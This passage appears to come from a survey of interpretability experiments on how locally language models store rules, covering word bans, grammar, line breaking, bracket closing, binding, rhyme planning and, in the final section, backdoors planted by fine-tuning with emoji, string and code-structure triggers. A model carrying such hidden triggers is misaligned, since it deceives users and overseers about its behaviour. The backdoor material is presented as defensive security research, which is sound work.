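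Part of this contrast is true by definition, since a failure requires the word to be probable under the ban. Pooling successes and failures avoids this problem. The ban then lowers the word's probability by about 0.56 on average in the top range, but barely changes it in the bottom range, where it rises by about 0.007. A removal count for a word ban therefore makes sense only on prompts where the model would otherwise be likely to say the word.

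Rana describes a conflict between the instruction and the model's tendency to produce the expected word. A similar conflict occurs in tasks that need more than a one-word answer, such as writing code. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99 per cent of coding constraints that agreed with their defaults. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against those defaults, and rewriting the constraints in a different format did not help.

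### Where success and failure part

To see when the banned word emerges, Rana used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer. The word's probability was near zero in every group up to layer 21, then diverged between successes and failures from layer 22 to layer 27. The earlier layers may still represent the word, but not yet in a form that the output step can read.

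The next table covers prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8. Its last two rows show how much the attention heads and the MLP of layer 27 add directly to the word's logit when the word is banned.

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability without the ban | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Final probability with the ban | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Attention, layer 27 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| MLP, layer 27 | +9.7 | +12.4 |

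If these averages were single probabilities, the ban would amount to a penalty of about 3.9 logits in successes and 0.9 in failures. No component here applies a penalty of this kind to the word's logit, though that would be the simplest way to implement a ban. Attention pushes against the word only slightly, and the MLP pushes towards it even when the model complies. Successes and failures differ by 2.8 logits in the MLP and 0.4 in attention, but the two groups look nearly identical without the ban. A successful ban therefore seems to work mostly by making the MLP promote the word less. However, the figures leave out rival words, and a push towards one word matters only relative to the pushes towards others.

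Rana then patched activations on 250 prompts, half of which were failures. At the last position before the answer, Rana replaced the residual stream after one layer with its value from the run without the ban.

| Change in the word's probability | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | Under 0.01 | Up by 0.01 to 0.03 | Up by 0.01 to 0.06 | Up by 0.02 to 0.07 | Up by 0.24 to 0.38 |
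| Failures | Under 0.01 | Down by 0.01 at most | Down by 0.05 to 0.14 | Down by 0.14 to 0.15 | Down by 0.11 to 0.14 |

Patching after layer 27 replaces everything the next token depends on, so the rise of 0.38 there is the ban's whole effect on these successes. Patching after layer 25 is more informative because layers 26 and 27 can still attend to the instruction at earlier positions. It raises the probability by at most 0.07, so those two layers are enough to redo about four fifths of the suppression. Other layers may also contribute to the suppression in an undisturbed run. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10, so no single layer's attention accounts for the effect at this position.

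In failures, patching lowers the word's probability, which means that the ban had raised it. But Rana drew the patching sample evenly from the five ranges of P₀, so it overrepresents failures from the lowest range, where naming the word most often backfires. About a fifth of the sample's failures come from that range, compared with a tenth of all failures.

### An attention pattern that explains nothing

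Rana found that the model attended more to the banned word than to "Do not" in 89.6 per cent of failures and 92.6 per cent of successes. This gives little support to the explanation that the model fails because this attention pattern makes the instruction work as a reminder of the word.

The pattern is of little use for predicting which prompts fail. Of the 2,500 prompts, 624 (25.0 per cent) fail. The pattern appears in about 559 failures and 1,737 successes, so prompts with the pattern fail 24.3 per cent of the time. The roughly 200 prompts without it fail slightly more often, at 32 per cent. An earlier version of the paper did not check the successes. Rana fixed several errors in the code and reran all the experiments for the corrected version, so figures from the earlier version are unreliable.

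Naming a forbidden word can backfire. The ban raised the word's probability in 27.2 per cent of failures, compared with 12.8 per cent of successes, and prompts where this happened failed about 41 per cent of the time. In most failures, however, the ban was too weak. It lowered the word's probability, but not enough, in 39.9 per cent of failures, and barely changed it in the rest.

These attention figures are averages over all heads in a layer, which could hide a few heads that behave differently in failures.

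### Counting the heads

*Forbidden Facts* (2023) examined which components of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, suppress a forbidden answer. Its prompts tell the model to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbid the correct answer. The study divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components (1,024 attention heads, 32 MLPs and the input embedding) and ranked them by how much each contributed to suppressing the answer. The top 35 components (28 heads and 7 MLPs) were together enough to reproduce the suppression.

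The number of components was almost the same in larger models, at 36 for 13 billion parameters and 34 for 70 billion. The largest model has about five times as many components in total as the smallest, so the share fell from 3.3 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If a ban spread through the available capacity, the number should have grown.

The 35 components varied widely in how they worked, and many relied on faulty heuristics. A ban on one word therefore involved a collection of partial mechanisms, even though the rule has only one condition.

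Removing these 35 components also might not stop the suppression, because backup components could continue it. The patching covered only direct contributions to the output at the last position, so the count would not include a head that marks the word as forbidden while the model reads the instruction.

Removing heads can reveal such indirect effects. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) disabled heads one at a time to study rebound, in which "do not mention X" makes X more probable. They placed up to 1,024 tokens of other text between the instruction and the point of measurement. Of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. The rest came from small contributions by many other heads. In total, 26.7 per cent of all heads contributed to rebound and 29.7 per cent to suppression.

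The heads counted here promote the banned word, so the count relates to the rule's failure. These heads may not respond to the ban at all. The comparison prompt omits the whole instruction, including the banned word, so any head that tends to repeat recent words would look like a rebound head. The nine models also include GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, which were not trained to follow instructions.

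Mann and colleagues found suppression mainly in layers 0 to 7 and small effects beyond layer 20, whereas Rana found the decisive differences in the last six layers. The two results may be compatible. Disabling an early head also changes everything that later layers compute from its output, so the measured effect includes those later changes. Rana's logit contributions measure only what each component writes directly to the output, and patching the last position misses anything that early layers do at the instruction. Early layers could therefore prepare a ban that late layers carry out. Testing this would require applying both methods to the same model and prompts.

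### Forbidding words by prompt, by blocking and by editing

In Taboo, a player describes a word, without using the related words listed on a card, so that others can guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave language models 194 Italian Taboo cards and forbade the words at three levels. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, as percentages of its descriptions. A valid description avoids the forbidden words, words with the same root, and the word to guess.

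| Way of forbidding the words | Valid | Contains a forbidden word | Contains only a related form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 52.1 | 12.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Blocking tokens in advance | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Blocking words as they appear | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Editing features at one layer | 55.7 | 31.4 | 11.9 |

Blocking in advance sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity. It is the nearest real equivalent of a penalty on one logit, but it blocked an average of 469 tokens per card because the program also blocks inflected forms and fragments. It also blocks too much: for a card that forbids the phrase "per la miseria", the program blocked 2,171 tokens because "per" and "la" are common Italian words. The other method lets the model write a whole word, checks it, and goes back if the word is forbidden. This avoids the excess blocking, but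 the decision then depends on several tokens together.

For the edit, Candussio and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features at layer 29 of 34. They found the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word, averaged these features' directions, and pushed the residual stream away from that average throughout the description. The prompt did not mention the forbidden words. If avoiding a word only required weakening one direction at one late layer, the edit should have worked about as well as blocking.

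The edit worked much less well, and even the improvement from 34.0 to 55.7 per cent may overstate its success. Of the edited model's descriptions shown to human guessers, 44.8 per cent switched to another language, usually English, French or Spanish, and a description in English automatically avoids most Italian words. The prompted model always stayed in Italian. The edit also barely reduced the share of descriptions containing only a related form, from 12.3 to 11.9 per cent.

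A small edit might still work despite the weak result. The experiment tried only one layer and chose features by how strongly they responded to a word, but those features may not be the ones that cause the model to write it. Averaging also weakens the edit, because with five forbidden words and directions nearly at right angles, each word gets only a fifth of the push it would get alone. The prompt contained no ban, so the experiment also couldn't show where the model stores one.

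A ban in the prompt also affected the rest of the description. People guessed the target from 23 per cent of the prompted descriptions, 38 per cent of those written under blocking, and 31 per cent of those from the edited model. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model instructed to avoid words becomes overly cautious and leaves out useful information.

The larger model gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI, produced valid descriptions for 97.4 per cent of cards when it could reason in writing first, and for 72.2 per cent when it could not. Reasoning may let the model check candidate words at many token positions before it answers. However, only the reasoning runs used a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Such penalties commonly also cover the prompt, which lists the forbidden words, so part of the gain may come from the penalty.

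### Banned concepts that stay readable

Psychologists have found that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes to detect 17 concepts and applied the probes to several versions of each prompt. One version of "Describe an arctic environment" never mentions a white bear, another asks the model to include one, and another forbids mentioning one.

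| Probe score at the concept's tokens | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Concept forbidden | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Concept requested | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The ban hardly reduced the scores, but they come from positions where the prompt names the concept, so the probe may only be detecting the word. Scores also rose when the prompt banned "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming the polar bear, but that description also conveys the concept.

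At the last token, by contrast, the excess in score over prompts without the concept peaks at 0.28 in layer 3 and shrinks in deeper layers. In layer 3, a ban scores higher than a request (0.67 against 0.37). The wording of the prompts may explain this, because "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept and "Include white bear in the description" does not.

Ramnauth and Scassellati report that banned concepts never appeared by name in the outputs, but they had excluded outputs that broke the ban. They kept 375 of the 408 outputs. If the other 33 were all violations, the model named the banned concept in about 8 per cent of outputs, hardly less than the 10 per cent when the prompt didn't mention the concept. This would fit the finding that a ban has little effect on a word that was already unlikely.

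They also argue that the banned concept still influenced the text, because the remaining outputs were slightly closer to it in meaning than outputs from prompts that never mentioned it (0.285 against 0.273 on a similarity score). Outputs under a ban on an unrelated concept, such as flowers, scored higher still, at 0.297. That comparison is also flawed, because 12.3 per cent of the outputs under the unrelated ban named the concept outright. The evidence that the banned concept influenced the text is therefore weak.

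Changes in attention were more localized. Averaged over all heads, attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower under a ban than under a request, but some heads attended to them more. The ten heads with the largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15, and head 4 of layer 14 had the largest. Nobody disabled these heads, so it is unknown whether they help the model follow the ban.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies, for each word, an activity pattern that makes the company's model Claude more likely to say that word later. Swapping the "soccer" pattern for the "rugby" pattern changed which sport Claude said it had in mind. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the matching pattern was weaker than when they told it to think about it, but much stronger than when they never mentioned it. The forbidden idea was therefore present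 in a form that can influence what Claude says. But the instruction concerned what to think about, so the experiment doesn't show how a model keeps a word out of its answer.

### How local a word ban is

The evidence for locality is strongest when locality is measured by the number of layers involved. In Qwen2.5-7B, successful and failed attempts to avoid a forbidden word diverge in the last six layers, and the last two layers can reproduce most of the suppression. These results apply to the step that carries out the ban, in one model and with one-word answers. The model processes the instruction in earlier layers, and the experiments don't show how many.

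In Llama 2, the ban involves 28 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, a small share but far more than a single-word rule needs in principle. Because these heads work in different ways, an engineer who wanted to monitor the ban would have to understand many of them separately. No one has yet measured how many heads can be removed before a ban fails, which would mean removing larger and larger sets of them and using random sets as a control.

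Changing a model's activations along a single direction can be enough to ban a word. In one example from Stolfo and colleagues, a written instruction alone failed to keep a word out of an answer, but subtracting the vector for including that word worked. The Taboo experiment shows that a carelessly chosen direction does much worse. Both methods act on the representation of the word, and neither shows that the model uses the same direction when it follows a written ban.

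Rana's largest difference is in an MLP, which contains thousands of neurons. None of these experiments tested those neurons one by one, so it is still unknown whether the ban depends on a few of them or most of them.

A ban also depends on at least two kinds of token position, the instruction that names the word and the position just before the word would appear. The word's first token can appear in only one place in a one-word answer, but in hundreds of places in a page of text. The same few layers would have to apply the ban at each of those places, even as the instruction gets further away.

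## Experiments on grammar, layout and relations between items

If the hypothesis is right, rules about structure and relations should involve more of a network than a ban on a word does. The largest body of evidence is on grammar, because every language model learns it and linguists have collected thousands of test sentences for each rule.

### Sixty-seven rules of English grammar

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues made the widest comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They used a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences for each. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as with "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

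The experimenters ran seven open models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on these pairs and recorded the residual stream after every layer at the last token of each sentence. For each phenomenon, they kept the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. That is 1,310 units in Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 units.

The selection was stable. When the experimenters split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and repeated the selection on each half, the two sets shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1 per cent for two random sets.

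Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for the same number of random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek 7B to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. Mistral 7B lost 12.7 points, and the other four models lost about 4 to 5.5.

Assuming every intact model scores 80 per cent, which is 30 points above guessing, the average drop is a quarter of that 30-point margin. The drop is 70 per cent of the margin in Gemma and 3 per cent in DeepSeek. So disabling 1 per cent of the units removes most of Gemma's ability to apply these rules and hardly any of DeepSeek's, although the selection procedure was the same.

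A small drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. DeepSeek may spread each rule over many more units, or have backup units that take over. It may also represent the rule along directions that don't line up with single units, a possibility that Kryvosheieva and colleagues raise. Or the procedure may have picked the wrong units, because it looks for a response at the end of the sentence, often after the mistake has occurred. A unit that responds after any mistake would be picked in both halves of the data, but the model would not need it to assign the probabilities that the test measures. Indeed, phenomena with more stable sets of units did not lose significantly more accuracy when the experimenters removed those sets.

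Gemma's large drop is better evidence of locality, but removing units selected for an unrelated phenomenon would be a stricter test than removing random units.

### Which rules share units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the sets of units for different phenomena. The table shows the average percentage of units that two phenomena share, for some of the benchmark's twelve categories.

| Category | With phenomena in the same category | With phenomena in other categories |
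|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these cats") | 68.9 | 10.1 |
| Subject–verb agreement ("cats sleep") | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Pronoun agreement ("she hurt herself") | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Ellipsis | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Irregular forms ("broken", not "broke") | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Quantifiers | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The units for the three kinds of agreement also overlap by 15 to 23 per cent, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for other kinds of grammar. Phenomena involving irregular forms or quantifiers share no more units within their category than outside it, so each mostly has its own units. No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena, though one unit in Gemma was selected for 52.

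Part of the agreement overlap may come from a general response to odd sentences. As a control, the experimenters replaced nouns or verbs to change a sentence's meaning while keeping it grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 per cent, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement.

Irregular forms are the closest in the benchmark to rules keyed to particular tokens, since a speaker has to learn "broken" and "eaten" word by word. The results fit the hypothesis that such rules have units of their own. But they can't show whether irregular forms need fewer units than agreement, because the experimenters selected 1 per cent of the units for every phenomenon. Having separate units also doesn't make a rule local, since two rules can share no units and both be widely distributed.

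However, a probe trained on one grammatical phenomenon usually worked on others. Both results can hold if all ungrammatical sentences shift the activations slightly along a common direction and each phenomenon also causes larger shifts in its own units. A probe can find the common direction, while a list of the most responsive units would consist mainly of those specific to each phenomenon.

The units also depend on the language. In Gemma, the agreement units for English overlapped by about 10 per cent with those for Russian and about 2 per cent with those for Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more of their units for subject–verb agreement (rank correlation 0.46).

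### Natural rules, counting rules and logic

In human languages, grammatical rules refer to the structure of a sentence. In "the keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearest noun, "cabinet". No known language has a rule like "the fifth word must be a negation". *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) tested whether models use the same parts to process these two kinds of rule.

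The experimenters wrote three natural grammars and three based on word position in each of English, Italian and Japanese. One position rule makes "doesn't" the fifth word ("a woman reads a doesn't chapter"), and another reverses the whole sentence. The experimenters gave six models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, ten sentences labelled as following or breaking a rule, then had them classify an eleventh. They used a gradient approximation to activation patching to rank the units in the outputs of the attention and MLP layers by how much each contributed to the right answer, and kept the top 1 per cent for each grammar.

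The sets of units for two natural grammars overlapped far more than the sets for a natural grammar and a position rule. Position rules shared few units with one another, so their combined set was about twice as large as that for the natural grammars. Removing the natural-grammar units lowered accuracy on natural grammars more than removing an equal number of position-rule units did.

The reverse test, on English and Italian position rules, was inconclusive. The two removals did not differ significantly, but the models had barely learned these rules and so had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.1 70B judged 96 to 98 per cent of sentences correctly in the natural English grammars, but only about 61 per cent for two of the three English position rules, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model, the removals had no selective effect on either kind of rule.

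Removing units that the experimenters had found with ordinary English also lowered accuracy on sentences with invented words, such as "a wug ungos the snorfle". Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that the units respond to hierarchical structure, whatever the words mean.

The three natural English grammars may share units simply because their wrong sentences all end in an article. The experimenters made these sentences by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a", so a model can reject them without analysing their structure. The sentences with invented words keep the articles. Wrong sentences under the position rules have various other endings, such as "doesn't" or "when?". If the model relies on the final article, its judgement would be closer to a token-keyed rule than to a hierarchical one.

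Models may also process different kinds of logical rules in different layers. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on three small models fine-tuned on logic puzzles with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". The experimenters gave a model a rule such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", replaced the activations at "happy" with those for "great" from another prompt, and asked whether Dave was great. In GPT-2, the answer matched the altered rule about half of the time when they made the change in the first layer, but only 5 per cent of the time by layer 6. The other two models showed a similar decline. With rules of the form "all blue things are nice", the rate did not fall below about 40 per cent at any layer.

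Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models settle the outcome of "if-then" early but return to "for all" in every layer, though they call this interpretation speculative. One reason to doubt it is that changing an earlier word's representation in the last layer cannot affect the answer, because no later layer can carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. A 40 per cent rate in that layer must therefore come from questions to which the model would have given the expected answer anyway. Such questions may be more common in the "for all" set.

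### Keeping to a line width

Layout rules depend on quantities that the text doesn't state. Tokens aren't labelled with their lengths, so a model continuing a document with lines of at most 50 characters has to compute how many characters the current line has used, what the limit is and how long the next word will be.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line. One prompt reaches the word "called" after 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit on the line, so the model should break it. If the next word were "tin", it would fit and no break would be needed.

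The model represents the character count along a curve rather than a single direction, although a linear probe can recover the count almost perfectly after the second layer. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through the activation space, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between them. On a straight line, 150 positions would have to be either very close together or spread over a very wide range of vector lengths. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable while all the vectors stay about equally long.

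The curve also makes comparison easy. As a simplified case, place the count i and the line width k on a circle, at angles θi and θk. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle θε before comparing them, which gives a score proportional to

cos(θ(k − i − ε))

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak at the right distance. The same kind of cosine lets a single head solve the pair-matching task in theory.

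Claude uses several attention heads with different offsets. One head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but the sum of several heads' outputs differs between the two cases. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. The model represents these two quantities at nearly right angles, so a flat boundary between "fits" and "does not fit" classified real cases with an AUROC of 0.91.

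The researchers confirmed that the model uses the count. Removing the six-dimensional subspace in one early layer substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

This structural rule is fairly local in terms of directions, with six for the count and two for the remaining space, but it is more distributed across heads. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and using eleven heads across the first two layers raises this to 0.97. Additional heads compare the count with the line width. No single head could build the curve, because each head in the first layer writes its contribution almost along a straight line.

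Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks a place in code diffs where a new count might start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it there, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption were mainly code symbols. Removing these heads to change the line-width rule would probably also affect how the model handles code.

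### Closing brackets

Ordinary models often break the structural rule that brackets must balance. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, gave seven models lines of code such as "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing brackets. Each model had to choose among four tokens, which stand for one, two, three and four closing brackets. All seven always got one and two brackets right, but most did poorly on three and four. The GPT-2 models never closed four brackets correctly.

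The experimenters calculated how much each attention head and each relevant MLP neuron directly added to the logits of the four tokens. They counted a head or neuron as right when it added the most to the correct token's logit. The table shows how many heads and neurons were right at least 70 per cent of the time.

| Model | Heads right for one number of brackets only | Heads right for two or more | Neurons right for one only | Neurons right for two or more |
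|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 4 | 626 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18 | 2 | 391 | 5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 27 | 7 | 852 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 4 | 1,893 | 2 |

The large number of parts that succeed at a single length exaggerates how many track nesting. A neuron that favours the three-bracket token on every prompt is right whenever the answer is three and wrong otherwise. Few parts succeed at two or more lengths, which requires responding to the code. One head in layer 30 of CodeLlama was right almost every time at all four lengths, better than the whole model's average of 96 per cent.

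Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because unreliable parts outweigh the reliable ones. They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from zero to about 100 per cent, so the model already had parts that could identify the right answer. Amplifying twenty heads in CodeLlama lowered its score on a general programming test only slightly, from 30.5 to 29.9 per cent.

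In Pythia, amplifying either of two sets of four heads, with no head in common, brought accuracy to about 100 per cent. This suggests that removing a few heads would not be enough to make the model fail. The researchers amplified heads instead of removing them, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have to be removed.

Studies of Llama 2 7B models allow a rough comparison between a structural rule and a word ban. Twenty heads directly favour the right bracket for at least one length, while *Forbidden Facts* identifies 28 heads that suppress a forbidden answer. The studies used different criteria, so the difference between 20 and 28 means little, but there is no evidence here that brackets need more heads than a banned word. In both cases the researchers found a collection of partial mechanisms, many of them faulty. The tiny bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model shows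 that the bracket rule itself requires much less.

### Who may read payroll

If a prompt contains "Alice may read payroll, Bob may not" and a user asks whether Bob may read it, the model has to connect "may not" with Bob. Recognising the words isn't enough, because "Bob may read payroll, Alice may not" contains the same words with the permissions reversed. Connecting items like this is called binding, and any relational rule written out in a prompt depends on it.

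Feng and Steinhardt studied binding in 2023 with lists of two or three groups of items. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), this and related work found that a model gathers information about a whole group at the group's last item. Attention can later use one member of the group to find that position and retrieve another member. In the payroll example, the end of the second clause would contain the information that this refusal is Bob's, and a question about Bob would direct attention there.

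In the usual, positional explanation of the retrieval step, the model determines that Bob is in the second clause, then retrieves the information in that clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two further possibilities. In a lexical mechanism, the model looks for the clause that contains "Bob". In a reflexive mechanism, it first obtains a pointer to the answer itself, then follows it. A pointer would help with the question "Who may read payroll?" because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "Alice" can't contain information about "payroll", which comes later.

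Their experiment separates the three by patching between prompts. Here is a version with file permissions in place of their foods and drinks:

| | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Alice may read payroll | Bob may read payroll |
| Clause 2 | Bob may read invoices | Alice may read contracts |
| Clause 3 | Carol may read contracts | Carol may read invoices |
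| Clause 4 | Dan may read budgets | Dan may read budgets |
| Question | What may Dan read? | What may Alice read? |

The experimenters copy the vector at the last token from the right-hand prompt into the left-hand one. If the vector contains "clause 2", the model answers "invoices". If it contains "Alice", the model answers "payroll", and if it contains a pointer to "contracts", the model answers "contracts". If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "budgets".

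Nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters used a mixture of positional, lexical and reflexive signals. In lists of 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, and many of the others came from nearby groups. A model that relied on position alone would therefore tend to give someone in the middle of a staff list a neighbour's permissions. The lexical and reflexive signals compensate for this. A mathematical model combining all three mechanisms predicted the language models' next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

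In Gemma 2 2B, the information needed for retrieval collects at the last token in layers 16 to 18, so this step is local in layers and token positions. Each patch replaced the entire vector, so the experiment can't show whether the step is also local in heads or units. The removal count is likely to be high, because blocking the positional signal would leave two others that can often lead to the same answer.

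To follow an access rule, the model must retrieve the permission and then disclose or withhold the file accordingly. These experiments don't test the second step.

### A rhyme that most models don't read from where it is decodable

Rhyme, a relation between the sounds of two words, lets researchers test whether a model uses information at the place where a probe finds it. A poet who has to rhyme with "grab it" could choose "rabbit" before writing the line or only when they reach its last word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first strategy planning and the second improvisation. It cites an experiment in which a model wrote a line ending in "like a starving rabbit". When the experimenters suppressed features for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead.

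Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for such a plan in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They focused on the line break within a couplet, the last position before the model starts the second line. Probes trained on 1,000 couplets could predict the coming rhyme word from the activations there. In all four Gemma models and the largest Qwen and Llama models, these probes did clearly better than probes at the next position. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

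To test causation, Ma and Rui ran the model on a couplet whose first line ended in "fright" and on another whose first line ended in "fear", then copied activations from the second run into the first. The table shows how often the model completed the couplet with a rhyme for "fear" when they patched all layers at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
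|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break had a substantial effect on the rhyme. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line while writing the second. Their line breaks may contain rhyme information only because attention copied it from that word, and the models may never use it. From the probe results alone, a researcher would have concluded that several of these models store the rhyme at the line break, where changing it has almost no effect.

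In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word can change the rhyme in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break starts to work. The effect of patching the line break peaks at layer 33, where 63 per cent of the couplets switch to the other rhyme.

Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They changed only the rhyme word, recorded these heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted them into an otherwise unaltered run. The rhyme switched in 57 per cent of the couplets, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole vector. Patching MLPs or random sets of heads had no effect. Patching the five heads one at a time also had no effect, so testing heads individually would not have identified them. All these patching results come from five pairs of prompts, and the peak effect ranged from 40 to 90 per cent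 between pairs.

Five heads is few for a relation between two words, and far fewer than the 28 involved in Llama 2's word ban. But these heads only move information about the rhyme to the line break. Other parts of the model must identify how the word sounds and find a word that matches. Ma and Rui also didn't remove the heads, so the model might still be able to rhyme without them by looking back at the original word.

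Other experiments disagree about how common planning is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering rhyme features changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, where patching the line break had almost no effect. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds signs of planning even in small models, at positions that differ between models. These results are compatible with Ma and Rui's, because steering can have an effect at a position the model doesn't normally rely on, and it can also act somewhere other than the line break.

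*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) supports the negative finding with 8,640 lines of verse from open models. The line break had no influence on the intended rhyme, and the models chose the rhyme only when they reached it. However, the study looked for a plan using features that each promote a particular word, so it could have missed a distributed or more abstract plan, such as one that encodes the sound of the rhyme without favouring any single word.

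## Rules planted by fine-tuning

The evidence so far on word bans and structural rules comes from separate experiments with different prompts, methods and criteria, so the results are hard to compare. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the rules themselves. They fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, until it gives a certain response whenever the input meets a certain condition. They can teach two copies of the model the same response from the same examples, changing only the condition. If one copy reacts to a word and the other to the form of a text, any difference in where they store the rule should come from the condition.

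Security researchers call a planted rule a backdoor, because an attacker could hide a harmful one in a model and then publish the model. Planted rules suit the removal count N(q) because a model that has learned one well almost never gives the response when the condition is absent. The score with no rule in force is therefore close to zero, and the share of the behaviour lost is the relative fall in how often the response appears. Unlike a ban on a name, a planted rule has a condition on the input, so the experiments mostly measure how a model recognises something in the prompt and passes the result on.

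### One token against five

Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) made the most closely matched comparison in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the same set of about 15,000 conversations. One copy learned no rule. Another learned to give a fixed reply whenever the prompt contained a certain emoji, which is a single token, and the third learned to do so whenever the prompt contained a certain string of five tokens. Both rules used the same altered examples and insertion points.

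The experimenters then copied the outputs of attention heads from the model without a rule into each of the other two, starting with the heads that had the largest effect when copied alone. They stopped when the altered model's next-token probabilities came within a fixed distance of those of the model without a rule. This took about 24 heads for the emoji and about 31 for the string, or 4 and 5 per cent of the model's 576 heads. When they disabled heads one at a time, heads in layers 20 to 25 had noticeably larger effects for the emoji, while the effects for the string were more even.

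The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is weak evidence. All the measurements come from one prompt, a question about the weather in London. Each condition had only one model, and two training runs with the same emoji might also differ by seven heads. Training changed only the attention weights, so the MLPs could not have learned either rule. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, also object that comparing a planted model with a clean one cannot separate the rule's effect from everything else that training changed. Both triggers are fixed strings, so the experiment compares a short token-keyed rule with a longer one.

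### Comments against code structure

A preprint posted in July 2026 compares fixed strings with changes in structure. Its experiments used CodeGen-350M, a 20-layer model that completes Python code. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained small add-on matrices, four per layer, which makes 80 groups of parameters. Of the eight conditions, three were fixed comments in the code and five were changes to the code itself, such as a renamed variable or a number written as a sum.

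| | Fixed comments | Code structure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted response when the condition holds | 91% | 31% |
| Planted response to ordinary code | 2% | 17.5% |
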